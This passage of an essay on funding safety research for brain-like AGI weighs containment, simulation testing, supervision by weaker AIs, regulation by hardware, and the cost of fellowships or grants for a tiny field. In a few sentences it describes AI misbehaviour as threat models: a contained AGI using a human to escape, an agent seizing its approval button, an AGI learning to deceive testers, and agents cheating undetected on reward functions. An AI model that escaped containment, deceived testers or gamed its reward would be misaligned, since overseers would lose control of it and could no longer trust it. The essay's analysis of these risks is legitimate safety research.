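Byrnes is sceptical for two reasons. First, he expects language models to remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programmer's editor, and never to become independent researchers. The August study makes that view harder to hold, at least for problems with a clear score. Second, and more persuasively, he thinks that by the time a brain-like system could contribute to alignment research, it could more easily invent superintelligence.

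A small group could prepare for automated researchers by turning vague problems into measurable ones. For example, it could build a set of toy worlds in which an agent can cheat without the reward function detecting it, and score each reward function by how often agents trained on it cheat. Automated researchers could then try thousands of reward functions. But people would first have to decide whether good behaviour in a toy world is evidence of good behaviour outside it.

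### What might carry over from existing safety work

Containment has a good chance of working on any AGI design. A secure computer restricts what a program can access regardless of how the program learned, so work on isolating language-model agents should help with brain-like AGI too. But a contained AGI is useful only if somebody acts on what it produces, and a clever system might use that person to escape.

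Testing may also carry over to brain-like AGI. Jacob Cannell's main hope, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, is to test new AGI designs in safe simulations, much as governments now test nuclear weapons in simulation. If an agent seized its approval button in a simulated office, that would be a very useful warning. Passing the test would be weaker evidence of safety, because a brain-like AGI keeps learning and might work out how to deceive people a month later. Cannell also complained that the world wasn't moving towards a shared standard for such tests.

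Supervision by weaker AIs looks less promising. To follow what a stronger AI is doing, a weaker one has to learn the same new ideas, and *Foom & Doom 2* warns that the weaker AI's motives might change as it learns them.

How well AI regulation would carry over to brain-like AGI depends mostly on how much hardware the technology needs. Governments could find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not ten chips in an office. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI would need little computing power, rules based on the size of a training run would miss the most dangerous projects. He thinks it is hopeless to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. If Greenblatt and Alexander are right, the first versions will probably run on large clusters that regulators already watch. Other measures wouldn't depend on hardware. Byrnes suggests, for example, that governments could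 announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models will help researchers who are trying to replace them with another kind of AI. Researchers who dislike chatbots can tell campaigners that they are on the same side, and describe their own methods as more controllable or easier to interpret. Byrnes thinks most of these researchers are sincere. If he is right about the danger, public alarm about chatbots could direct money to a more dangerous kind of AI.

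Early work might also aim at the wrong design. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that brain-like AI is only one of many possible successors to language models, some safer than others. The risk is greatest for research on social instincts, which is useful mainly if developers want to copy human drives and build something that can have them. Research on reward functions is less exposed because it applies to anything trained by reward. Methods for interpreting neural networks may also still apply if the design changes, since Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning too.

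### A field of one to five people

A field this small could disappear. Suppose each researcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces those who go. A field of one researcher has a 41 per cent chance of being empty after five years. The chance is about 7 per cent for a field of three and about 1 per cent for a field of five. These figures assume that people leave independently. If all five worked for one institute and it changed its priorities, the field would be hardly safer than a field of one.

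Byrnes's public writing limits the damage, since a newcomer could learn most of his theory from it. But she would find it harder to recover his sense of which experiments to believe, or his reasons for giving up on particular ideas, and she might well spend a year rediscovering that one of those ideas doesn't work.

A single researcher also has nobody paid to disagree with him. Informal readers such as Seth Herd sometimes catch mistakes, but they have no duty to look for them. If the field's one theory had a subtler error, a developer might build the theory into a product before anyone noticed.

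Few people would be available to advise developers when they most needed help. Suppose a company found the missing method and wanted help with its reward function that month. It could call Byrnes, but it might hesitate to show its code to someone employed by Astera, a potential rival. If he agreed to help, he would have to judge the neuroscience, the training environment and the tests largely by himself. A second company that called the same week might have to wait. A written guide and a few people who could apply it to an unfamiliar design would help a great deal, even if none of them had solved the whole problem.

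### Cheap insurance or a large field

At an assumed $200,000 per researcher per year, three fellowships lasting three years would cost $1.8 million. They would protect the field against one person's departure and give Byrnes's ideas regular criticism, ideally from people his employer didn't pay. A request for proposals offering ten grants of $150,000 would cost $1.5 million and take up reviewers' time. It would suit well-defined work such as experiments with reward functions, and would probably attract people who don't want to change careers. But many of them would leave when their grants ran out, so it would preserve less knowledge than the fellowships would.

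A field of 100 people would cost $20 million a year. Under the square-root rule, going from three people to six adds 0.72 units of work a year for $600,000, and going from six to 100 adds another 7.6 units for $18.8 million. Each dollar spent on the first three people added therefore buys about three times as much work as a dollar spent on the next 94. Under the logarithmic rule, it buys nearly eight times as much.

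Someone who shared all of Byrnes's beliefs might still want 100 people working on safety. If superintelligence could follow the first impressive result within months, and the problem is large and slow to solve, six people are nowhere near enough, and it would hardly matter if the later millions in funding brought a poor return. But experienced supervisors are scarce, so most of the 100 would have to train themselves. Some would probably switch to studying how the cortex learns, which is exciting and has obvious commercial value, and a large safety field might then make the danger arrive sooner.

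For someone who thinks brain-like AGI has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of coming first, it makes more sense to start with the small options. They would also produce information that nobody has now. If a request for proposals drew three serious applications, a funder would know that money alone couldn't build the field, and if it drew fifty, she could expand within a year. She would have time to wait for that result, whereas waiting for a convincing brain-like system could use up most of the time Byrnes expects anyone to have.
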